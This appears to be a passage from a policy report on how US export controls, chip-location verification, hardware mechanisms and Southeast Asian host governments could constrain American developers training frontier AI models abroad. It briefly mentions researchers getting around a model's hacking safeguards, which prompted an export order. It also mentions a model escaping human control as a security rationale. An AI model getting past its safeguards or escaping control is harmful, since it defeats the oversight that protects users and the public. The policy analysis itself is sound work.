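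Even then, the American developer could rent from a cloud with no American parent, such as G42's. The United States could require the developer to report the run, or to use only clouds that check whether a run has been approved. It could also require the foreign cloud to report the run as a condition of its chip licenses. A duty on the developer would depend on the developer's honesty, although its executives would face penalties at home for lying. A license condition would give the government a second source of information, but only if the cloud needed a license and wanted to keep buying American chips. With both, the government could compare the developer's account of a run with the cloud's.

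## Export controls on chips and on remote access to them

A license condition can help enforce a training rule abroad only if American law still applies to the chips after they leave the United States. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and enforces, do apply to an advanced chip wherever it goes and whoever owns it. Until November 2026, however, they did not cover *remote access*, the use of chips over a network without owning or receiving them. BIS has now restricted remote access for companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, but the new rule leaves American developers largely free to train abroad.

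### How American law follows a chip

The regulations control three kinds of transaction. An *export* sends an item out of the United States, a *reexport* sends it from one foreign country to another, and a *transfer (in-country)* changes its user or its use within one foreign country. Suppose a Malaysian company buys chips from the United States and sells them to a company in Jakarta, which sells them to its neighbor. BIS can require a license for each sale, even though no American takes part in the second or third. Putting the chips to a new use in the same building can also count as a transfer.

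Many advanced chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. BIS covers such chips through the *foreign direct product rule*, which extends American law to foreign-made items that are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or that come from a factory whose main equipment is such a product. All makers of advanced chips depend on American design software or machines, so the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has kept a version of the rule that applies to these chips worldwide.

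BIS mainly uses *total processing performance* (TPP) to decide which chips count as advanced. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The result is the same for 8-bit arithmetic, because the chip performs twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long.

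### Why renting was outside the rules

Exports, reexports and transfers involve an item, which can be a physical good, software or technical information. A customer who rents a cluster receives only the results of its own computation from the data center, not any of these items. In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the regulations. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies relied widely on these opinions and a related one from 2011, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

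The distinction between exporting chips and providing remote access to them mattered little while remote customers mostly rented ordinary servers. It created a large gap in the controls once the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022. INF Tech, for example, leased Blackwell chips in Jakarta.

### Changes from 2023 to mid-2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted chip purchases made through foreign subsidiaries. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published in October of that year, introduced the *headquarters test*, which requires a license for sales to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. The test also applies to companies from Macau and from "Country Group D:5", a BIS list of more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes that includes China, Iran and North Korea. It did not apply to companies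 that rented access to chips instead of buying them.

The Biden administration issued a much broader rule a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send advanced chips to any user in any country, with exceptions for allies and small orders. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* puts the small-order limit at a total processing performance (TPP) of 26,900,000 a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s.

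The Diffusion Rule also created the first export control on model weights. It applied to unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a fifth of the compute of the example run. A developer that pre-trained such a model in Oregon and wanted to continue in Abu Dhabi would have been exporting the weights. The rule also covered some weights that developers produced abroad with American chips. Copying finished weights back to the United States would not have needed a license, because that is an import.

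The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote these controls to prevent theft and to keep frontier models from American adversaries. In explaining the rule, BIS argued that sending an advanced model to any foreign country raises the risk of theft, even when the country is an ally with good export controls. But it also concluded that American developers may need to build large clusters abroad for the United States to keep its lead. The rule therefore aimed to secure American training abroad and did not address whether the model itself would be safe.

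One provision barred an American company with the broadest type of advance authorization from placing more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and a group of close allies, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a trade-compliance website. It also capped the share in any single country outside that group at 7%. An American cloud company with the equivalent of 2 million H100s could therefore have put 140,000 of them in the UAE, slightly fewer than the 160,000 the example run needs, and a smaller company could have put fewer there.

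The rule never took practical effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce it. The text remained in the regulations for another year and a half, and Morrison Foerster describes continuing confusion about which parts still applied. BIS published guidance on the chip controls on May 31, 2026, but the controls still did not cover remote access.

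Congress was considering a more direct solution. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the regulations, to let BIS control remote access to items as well as their movement. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Mayer Brown still described it as pending on June 30, and it lapses in early January 2027 unless it becomes law. The bill covers access by foreign persons, so even if it became law, BIS could not use it against an American company that rents chips in its own name.

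### The rule of November 2026

BIS acted without waiting for the bill. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force first and take comments on afterwards. In an unusual press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

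The main provision is a new section of the regulations, 744.24. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides a "significant" volume of compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. BIS will decide license applications case by case.

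The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the restrictions to data centers "wherever located", depending on where the customer has its headquarters. A data center in Norway needs a license to serve Alibaba, while one in Malaysia doesn't need one under section 744.24 to serve Microsoft. The news article *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) could mislead readers on this point because it describes the restrictions as applying to data centers in countries under arms embargoes.

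The threshold applies to a single data center or to several *linked data centers*, sites that share resources over a network and operate as one. Without this provision, an operator could have split a Chinese customer's cluster between two neighboring buildings, each below 12,000,000 TPP. A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected companies. That would give it plenty of capacity for experiments, but it could not easily combine the chips for one large training run.

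"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as it did in the 2024 KYC proposal. The rule also directs data centers and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, so a shell company like the one in the hard-drive story would not be enough to protect a data center.

An exporter needs a license only if it has this knowledge at the time of the transaction. If a Thai data center has no Chinese customers when it receives its chips and signs one a year later, the exporter has not broken the rule. The data center's owner or operator then needs a license before it starts to provide compute above the threshold. BIS treats the new use as a transfer within the country, even if the data center took no part in the original export.

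Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that keep serving them without one will "face future export restrictions". This penalty is milder than the fines and prison terms for ordinary violations, perhaps because a data center that keeps an old customer has not exported or transferred anything since the rule took effect. The grace period is long enough for a Chinese company already using a cluster to complete a 90-day training run.

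The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that people see online. The operator of a large Malaysian cluster could therefore let ByteDance use it to recommend TikTok videos without a license, but would need one to let ByteDance train Doubao there. The same chips can do both jobs, and the customer can switch from one to the other overnight. An operator that relies on the exemption will have to monitor how its customers use the chips or take their word for it.

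BIS separately requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer is, because it sees a high risk that the chips will be sent on to other countries. Several of these countries' governments have responded with their own checks. The license requirement excludes companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the shipment.

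The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements "significant but contestable". Data centers that served Chinese customers before November can point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which BIS never withdrew. BIS's explanation also leaves unclear whether to count compute per customer or across all customers, since it refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. If a data center rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese customers, it provides 15,800,000 TPP in total, but no single customer comes near the threshold. Companies can comment to BIS on these questions until January 19, 2027.

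### How much training the threshold allows

A threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 3.1×10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so 760 of them perform about 2.4×10²⁴. This is roughly a fortieth of the California law's threshold of 10²⁶ and less than a quarter of the EU's 10²⁵. The cluster would need more than ten years to reach the California threshold. Renting it for 90 days would cost about $4.5 million at October prices.

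The limit is on computing speed, so a Chinese company can lawfully use 760 H100s for as long as it likes but would exceed the limit by renting 2,000 for a week. This suits BIS because an operator knows how many chips it has rented out before the customer starts using them. A training-stage rule with a FLOP threshold, however, is based on total computation.

The next table shows how the limit applies to the Chinese clusters described earlier and to the American developer's cluster. The assumptions about the chips are the same as in the earlier comparison of those clusters.

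| Cluster | Chips | TPP | Multiple of the threshold | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 760 H100s | 12 million | 1 | 2.4×10²⁴ |
| Unnamed company, Malaysia | 2,400 H100s | 38 million | 3 | 7×10²⁴ |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,304 GB200s | 92 million | 8 | 1.8×10²⁵ |
| Tencent, Osaka and Sydney | 15,000 Blackwell chips | 600 million | 50 | 1.2×10²⁶ |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 B200s | 1.4 billion | 120 | 2.8×10²⁶ |
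| American developer in the example | 160,000 H100s | 2.5 billion | 210 | 5×10²⁶ |

All the reported Chinese clusters are above the threshold, including two that are far too small for a frontier run. The limit is low because the Bureau of Industry and Security wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, and running a model takes fewer chips. A modest cluster can also train a good model. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so a foreign data center offering that cluster today would be at almost three times the limit.

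### The American developer under the new rule

The American developer in the example would use a cluster 210 times the threshold, but section 744.24 would not apply because the developer is headquartered in the United States. The section still would not apply if the developer trained through an Emirati subsidiary, because the UAE is not under an American arms embargo and the subsidiary's ultimate parent is American.

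The license requirements for the chips themselves could still affect the developer, depending on the host country and who owns the hardware. The November rule restored the October 2023 requirements for a group of countries that includes the Gulf states.

| Where the developer trains | License to deliver new chips? | License for the developer's remote use? |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | No | No |
| Malaysia, on an American company's chips | No, but the exporter must report the shipment | No |
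| Malaysia, on a foreign cloud company's chips | Yes | No |
| UAE | Yes | No |

The government therefore has the most control over new sites in the Gulf and very little over a site in Europe. It has no license to withhold when a developer rents chips that are already in place. An American company would also need no license to place its own chips in someone else's building in Malaysia. BIS would learn of the shipment from the exporter's report, but not of any planned training run.

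The rule, which is intended to stop Chinese companies from training abroad, could help the developer find a cluster. If Chinese companies have to leave data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, and operators cannot get licenses to keep serving them, the operators will need new customers quickly. An American developer that has money and needs no license under section 744.24 would be very attractive to them. The departures would also ease the shortage of available chips, which is one of the main practical obstacles to American offshoring.

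### The export order against Anthropic

The government has already used export law to restrict an American developer's models, though the order did not concern training. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice that particular exports need a license. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the legal-analysis site Just Security. This one required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown, it followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities.

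Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. The department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented use of export law. Mayer Brown identifies two main problems. The 2018 statute defines "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and the letter did not name one. The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, which contradicts the three advisory opinions. It also relied partly on a provision about military intelligence in countries such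 as China and Russia, but applied to every foreign person.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Members of Congress also sent Lutnick questions in a letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

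If courts accepted the department's reasoning, the department could use a similar letter to block offshoring. A developer in California that trains in Abu Dhabi has to send its code there, and the data center operator's foreign administrators may be able to access the weights. BIS could require a license for the code or the weights. It could also act within days, which is a great advantage when a training run lasts 90 days. But it would have to make new legal arguments, because the November rule removed the Diffusion Rule's category for model weights from the control list. And a developer that started from random weights abroad, using code similar to what others have published, could argue that it had exported nothing important.

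### Using export licenses to enforce a safety rule

A condition on a chip export license would have a firmer legal basis than a letter about models. Suppose Congress has enacted the approval rule and G42 wants another 50,000 GB200s for its site in Abu Dhabi. BIS could license the shipment on condition that G42 does not start any training job of 5×10²⁶ FLOP or more until the customer shows that the American regulator has approved the job. G42 would have good reason to comply because it needs more licenses to complete the site.

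The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already places conditions on chip exports that cover much more than the chips' destination. The criteria on its website for data centers that want a general authorization cover physical, cyber and personnel security and respect for human rights. The January 2026 rule on sales to China, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount that American customers receive. The exemption for recommender systems is also a useful precedent because it depends on what kind of computation the customer runs, as a safety condition would.

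Conditions on individual licenses would not cover chips sent to Portugal, where no license is necessary, or to American owners in Malaysia. To cover these cases, BIS could write a new control modeled on section 744.24. A company would need a license to supply chips anywhere if it knew that the data center would use them for a large training run without American approval. The provision on later changes of use would extend this to chips already abroad, so an operator would need a license to turn them over to such a run. Operators would then have the same duty when serving an American developer that they now have when serving a Chinese one.

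This would require the government to decide that AI safety falls within the purposes of export control. The 2018 statute allows controls for national security and foreign policy, and the Diffusion Rule's rationale was that advanced models threaten national security because they could help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Requirements to protect the weights and to test whether a model could help with weapons fit that rationale easily. A requirement that the developer prove its model acceptably safe in every respect is harder to justify, although the government could argue that a model escaping human control would also threaten national security.

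Much would depend on whether Congress had expressly applied the approval rule to Americans training abroad. If it had, BIS could present the condition as a way to help enforce the rule. If Congress had left foreign training out, the developer would argue that Congress had chosen not to restrict it and that BIS could not do so through chip licenses. The FRONTIER Act's apparent limit on using export rules against catastrophic risk could also be an obstacle. The 2018 statute would help the government because it exempts most BIS actions from the usual procedures for challenging an agency. But a company could still claim that BIS had gone beyond the statute, as Anthropic's customer did.

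The November rule is also a safer legal basis for such a control than the June order because it doesn't treat remote access as an export. It regulates the delivery and use of physical chips, over which BIS has clear authority, and considers remote access only as an intended use of those chips. Wiley Rein read the rule as narrowing the older opinions without overturning them. The control would be weakest when applied to a change of use, because it takes an aggressive reading of "transfer" to say that a data center in Lisbon needs U.S. permission to rent its existing chips to a different American customer.

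A license condition binds the data center operator and the chip supplier, not the developer. If the operator broke the condition, BIS could refuse further licenses, fine the operator or blacklist it, but the finished weights would already be in California. To punish the developer or stop it from using the model, the government would need a separate law, such as one controlling what Americans may do abroad.

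### Chips that do not depend on American technology

Export conditions work because buyers need American chips. Nvidia dominates the market, and the other important AI chips outside China, such as Google's and Amazon's, are also mostly American. A data center that rejected BIS's conditions would currently have trouble getting enough AI chips.

China is the main source of alternative chips, and its largest technology companies are already turning to domestic suppliers. If those suppliers eventually produced enough to export, a Malaysian operator could equip a data center without BIS approval.

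American law may apply even to some of these chips. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate the regulations, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their products made by advanced factories in other countries, because it reduces the ways those factories can show that a chip is outside the strictest controls. But American law is hard to enforce on a Huawei chip in Johor if neither the seller nor the buyer needs anything from the United States.

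For some time, Chinese chips would be a poor way for the American developer to get around export controls. The developer would have to adapt its software to unfamiliar hardware, find tens of thousands of chips that Chinese companies also want, and risk prosecution at home for using them. Other customers could switch more easily. As they did, foreign data centers would depend less on American licenses, and BIS would lose influence over the operators that an American developer might rent from.

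Strict conditions could speed up this change by giving buyers a reason to look elsewhere. The effect depends on how many customers a condition inconveniences. The November rule affects every sizable Chinese customer of a foreign data center, and billions of dollars in orders are already moving as a result. A condition that applied only to runs of 5×10²⁶ FLOP or more would affect a few developers worldwide, so most operators would have no reason to give up Nvidia's chips over it.

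## Verifying where chips are located

Limits on where chips may go are useful only if someone can check where the chips are. *Location verification* means checking roughly where a chip is after its sale. American officials want it mainly to catch smugglers who take chips to China. The American developer in the example would train on chips that were where they should be, so location verification could help a regulator only indirectly, by showing which foreign sites have enough chips for a large run.

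### Measuring distance by delay

The method most researchers favor depends on the limited speed of light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number stops anyone from reusing an old reply. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

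Light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. Because the signal has to go there and back, each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometers of distance:

maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a signed reply from a chip within 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. Mainland China is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. But Kuala Lumpur, the Indonesian island of Batam and all of Johor are within 600 kilometers, so a chip at the Nusajaya site in Johor could give the same result as one in central Singapore.

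A chip 20 kilometers away could in theory reply in 0.2 milliseconds, and a reply that fast would rule out most of Johor. In practice, equipment at each end of the connection adds delay. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites earlier research that put this delay at about 5 milliseconds, equivalent to up to 500 kilometers.

A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply is weak evidence that it is far away. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that a message from Seoul takes about as long to travel to Shanghai and back as to Bratislava and back, though Bratislava is roughly nine times farther away. In the report's example, a server in Osaka gets a reply from a chip in Tokyo in 9.3 milliseconds, so the chip must be within 933 kilometers and cannot be in China.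 A chip in Shanghai takes 48.5 milliseconds to reply, which means it could be up to 4,848 kilometers away, so the regulator cannot rule out China and has reason to investigate.

Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. IAPS estimates that such methods are accurate to between 10 and 1,000 kilometers, depending on the algorithm and the number of servers nearby. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell two neighboring data centers apart.

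### Comparison with other methods

Satellite positioning is far more precise, but a chip inside a data center may not receive the signal, and faking an ordinary GPS signal is cheap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that the authenticated signals from newer satellite services may be harder to fake. Using them would still require a receiver.

| Method | Accuracy | New hardware | Cost | General weaknesses |
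|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | 10–1,000 km | Probably none on recent chips | Under $1 million for firmware; $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | Variable networks, distorted timing, stolen keys, compromised servers |
| Satellite positioning | 3–100 m in good conditions | Receiver and antenna | Equipment at every site | Poor reception indoors, false signals |
| Operator's declaration | Depends on the operator's honesty | None | Low | False or forged records |
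| Physical inspection | Individual chips | None | High | Staged visits, changes between visits |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates the cost of using signal delay to verify where chips are. Even its highest annual estimate is less than 2% of what the American developer would pay to rent GB200s for its run. But the method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it would not detect chips diverted during shipping or storage.

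Avellar and Grunewald rate both delay measurement and on-site inspection as highly effective, and would combine them. Delay measurements could run continuously, and inspectors could visit when a result looked wrong. Inspectors can make mistakes too. In a 2026 case, American prosecutors allege that smugglers displayed dummy servers with copied serial numbers for an inspection.

The same paper describes a cheaper alternative to a visit. An agency picks a few chips at random by serial number and tells the owner to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips were in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. Data centers already replace faulty chips, so removing a few more would cause little disruption. Embassies, however, would need secure storage and trained staff.

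How secure a method needs to be depends on who might cheat. The least threatening group IAPS describes, which includes American technology companies, spends little on evasion and very much wants to avoid getting caught. IAPS thinks accurate but insecure methods are probably enough for this group, so a regulator might learn where an American developer trains by requiring the developer to report it.

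### Tests on real chips

Researchers have shown that delay-based verification can work on AI chips, but little public data shows how well it works at scale. Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100. The prototype used Google cloud servers, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so a working system might not need a dedicated network. Google reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

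The best-documented measurements concern the chip's identity. Someone with physical access and advanced equipment might be able to extract a chip's secret key, which would undermine the signature. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes a chip's many processing units race to update a shared counter. The order in which they finish differs between chips and serves as a fingerprint.

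The researchers ran the program 480 times on 24 rented H200s. Comparing one new fingerprint with the stored ones identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two raised this to 100%. The test was small, and they have not shown that fingerprints remain stable as chips age, heat up or move.

Each run also took about 2.9 seconds. A 1% variation in that time, or 29 milliseconds, would change the distance estimate by 2,900 kilometers, enough to confuse Singapore with mainland China. The method would need very consistent timing before it could replace the keys.

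### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia built location verification into optional software in 2025 and demonstrated it privately, according to sources cited in Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). When Nvidia announced the monitoring service in December 2025, it stressed that installation would be optional for customers. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026).

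The customer installs a small program on its servers. The program sends Nvidia data on each chip's power use, temperature, errors and utilization, but cannot change the chip's settings. It also checks the chip's identity and firmware through *attestation*, in which the chip signs a report on its state and Nvidia compares it with the expected values. According to Nvidia, attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. A developer could therefore rent a large cluster of older chips that the system cannot fully check.

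On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that would let them verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, but OpenAI alone was using far more than that at the end of 2025.

Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The requirement applies only to neoclouds, so it does not cover a large American cloud provider's site in Malaysia or a data center that a developer builds for itself.

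### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make location verification mandatory. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced that May, would require the Commerce Department to mandate it for advanced chips within 180 days. By July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several ways to comply: periodic on-site audits, delay measurements, other mechanisms the department approved, or certifications by a U.S.-headquartered company that kept secure control of the chips.

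The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a later version in March 2026. The bill gives the department a year to require a mechanism on chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the department could choose inspections instead of delay measurements. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be unannounced, and advance notice would give a dishonest owner time to prepare.

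In early December, negotiators were considering adding the bill to the annual defense authorization act, which Congress nearly always passes. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The group probably includes this bill.

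The act would do little about the American developer even if it passed. Its mechanisms are meant to show whether someone has illegally diverted chips to "destinations of concern", and Malaysia and Portugal are not among them. If the developer rented chips from an American company in Johor, that company might be able to comply by certifying that it still controlled them. Chips already in a foreign data center would also appear to fall outside the requirement unless someone moved them, sold them or put them to a use that counted as a transfer.

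### Disputes over feasibility and trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require its own tool has since made it harder to argue that verification is infeasible, at least for its newest chips.

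Trust is a harder problem for chip makers. Transformer reports that Nvidia fears losing foreign customers who suspect its chips of spying on them or containing a kill switch. In 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration labeled some American graphics processors a security risk and asked about possible backdoors, according to GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). Nvidia says its chips contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Besides security, China's objections serve its interest in promoting its own chips and keeping its access to smuggled ones.

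Supporters reply that measuring a delay reveals nothing about the data on a chip. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, says companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read private messages.

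This is a good answer for a simple delay measurement but less convincing for Fleet Intelligence, which sends an American company a continuous record of how hard each chip is working. Customers can inspect the program's source code, which should reassure them that it does not copy their models, but some governments may still object to the reporting.

Foreign customers also have reason to wonder whether location reporting will lead to stricter controls. IAPS discusses "region locking", in which a chip would slow down or stop working if its location could not be verified. The Chip Security Act does not require this, but a future government could more easily demand it once chips report their location.

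### What location does not show

A chip's location does not show who is using it, a point CSET makes about remote rental in particular, according to Voltgrid News. This gap is large even for enforcing export controls, the purpose the technology was designed for. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Location checks could help find the smuggled chips, but a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass. Location also does not show whether a chip is training a model or answering users' questions.

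A register of chips by site would still narrow a regulator's search. At 40% utilization, a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP needs at least 21,000 GB200s to finish within nine months. The regulator could rule out every site with much less computing power than that, unless a fast network linked it to others. That would leave only a handful of known foreign sites, and the regulator could ask their operators who was renting the chips. The regulator would need reliable chip counts for each site, and delay measurements alone are too coarse to provide them where data centers are close together.

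### Attesting to the workload

Researchers have proposed ways for a data center or a chip to prove what it has been computing. These methods would prove much more than the attestation in Fleet Intelligence, which confirms that a chip is genuine and has the right firmware but does not identify the customer's program.

The simplest proposal is a *compute provisioning audit*, in which an independent auditor checks a cloud provider's records to see how much computing capacity it has supplied to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald think this could be ready in about a year and rate it as moderately effective. An audit could show, for example, that an American company had used 64,000 chips for three months. But the auditor would need access to the provider's records, and a foreign provider doesn't have to grant it unless its own government or a chip license requires it.

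A second approach would check the training itself. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a short fingerprint of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and an inspector could later repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. This could show how much compute went into a model without making the weights public. The method would require changes to chip firmware and substantial cooperation from the developer.

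Other proposals would build the rules into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes chips that could verify how a cluster is connected and, if regulations required it, limit how many chips could work together. A limit of a few thousand chips would make a frontier run impractical but still allow smaller jobs.

The most ambitious version is a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee* (FlexHEG), a secure processor attached to each AI chip that can check and restrict what the chip does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that strong FlexHEGs would make location verification unnecessary, because regulators could rely on them to enforce the rules anywhere. To enforce the approval rule in the example, the processor could block a run from continuing past 5×10²⁶ FLOP without a signed approval from the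 regulator.

None of these hardware systems is close to general use. Even a software version may need new chips, because the H100's protection against reinstalling older firmware is probably not secure enough, according to the same paper. Major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, and the chips already in foreign data centers would keep working without them. Foreign buyers would also have to accept hardware that stops training when an American regulator withholds approval, which is very close to the kill switch Nvidia says its chips do not have.

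## Enforcement by host countries in Southeast Asia

A host country's government can inspect a data center without waiting for a chip to report its location. It can also prosecute the people who work there and, in an extreme case, cut off the electricity. Since 2025, governments in Southeast Asia have used some of these powers to find out where American chips went and who rented them. None of the publicly known cases concerned the safety of a training run.

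### Powers that only the host has

A state's officials may not search premises or seize property in another country without that country's consent. BIS can ask to visit a data center in Johor and refuse future chip licenses if the owner says no, but only Malaysian officials can enter against the owner's wishes. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, took part voluntarily when BIS checked it in June 2025. When the FBI wanted to trace chips that Megaspeed had bought, it asked Indonesia for help, and Indonesian officials raided the office of the company's subsidiary there, as Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*.

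The host also decides whether a data center gets land, planning permission and a grid connection. Singapore used this power when it paused approvals of new data centers from 2019 to 2022, largely because of their electricity use. The cluster in the example would need about 190 megawatts, including cooling. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, puts the maximum demand of Malaysia's 117 data centers at about 23,500 megawatts, so the cluster would need less than 1% of that.

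A utility could disconnect such a site in minutes. The developer would lose little work, since developers save copies of a model throughout training, but it would need another large cluster to continue. However, the government would need a legal ground for cutting the power. The operator has a supply contract, and disconnecting a customer that had broken no local law would worry other investors.

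Prosecution is a weaker threat to the developer. Its managers are in California, so the host country would struggle to prosecute anyone except the data center operator and its local staff. US extradition requests are also limited, because treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. If Malaysia has no law against training without approval, it would normally have no duty to extradite someone who broke a US law against it.

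### Malaysia's economic stake

Data center and cloud projects made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa. The 86 projects were worth RM123.5 billion, or about US$30 billion. Only 55 of the 117 approved data centers were operating in November, according to Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

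Strict enforcement against Chinese tenants could reduce this investment in Malaysia. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the American remote-access rule of November 2026. A property consultant said on the record that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble getting funding.

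Leniency could cost a host country more, because the United States says it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and could impose broader trade or import restrictions on them (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). The United States is also Malaysia's largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion of approved investment in the same nine months, compared with around RM38 billion from China. Malaysia therefore has good reason to do what is needed to keep receiving American chips, but little reason to look for violations that the United States has not raised.

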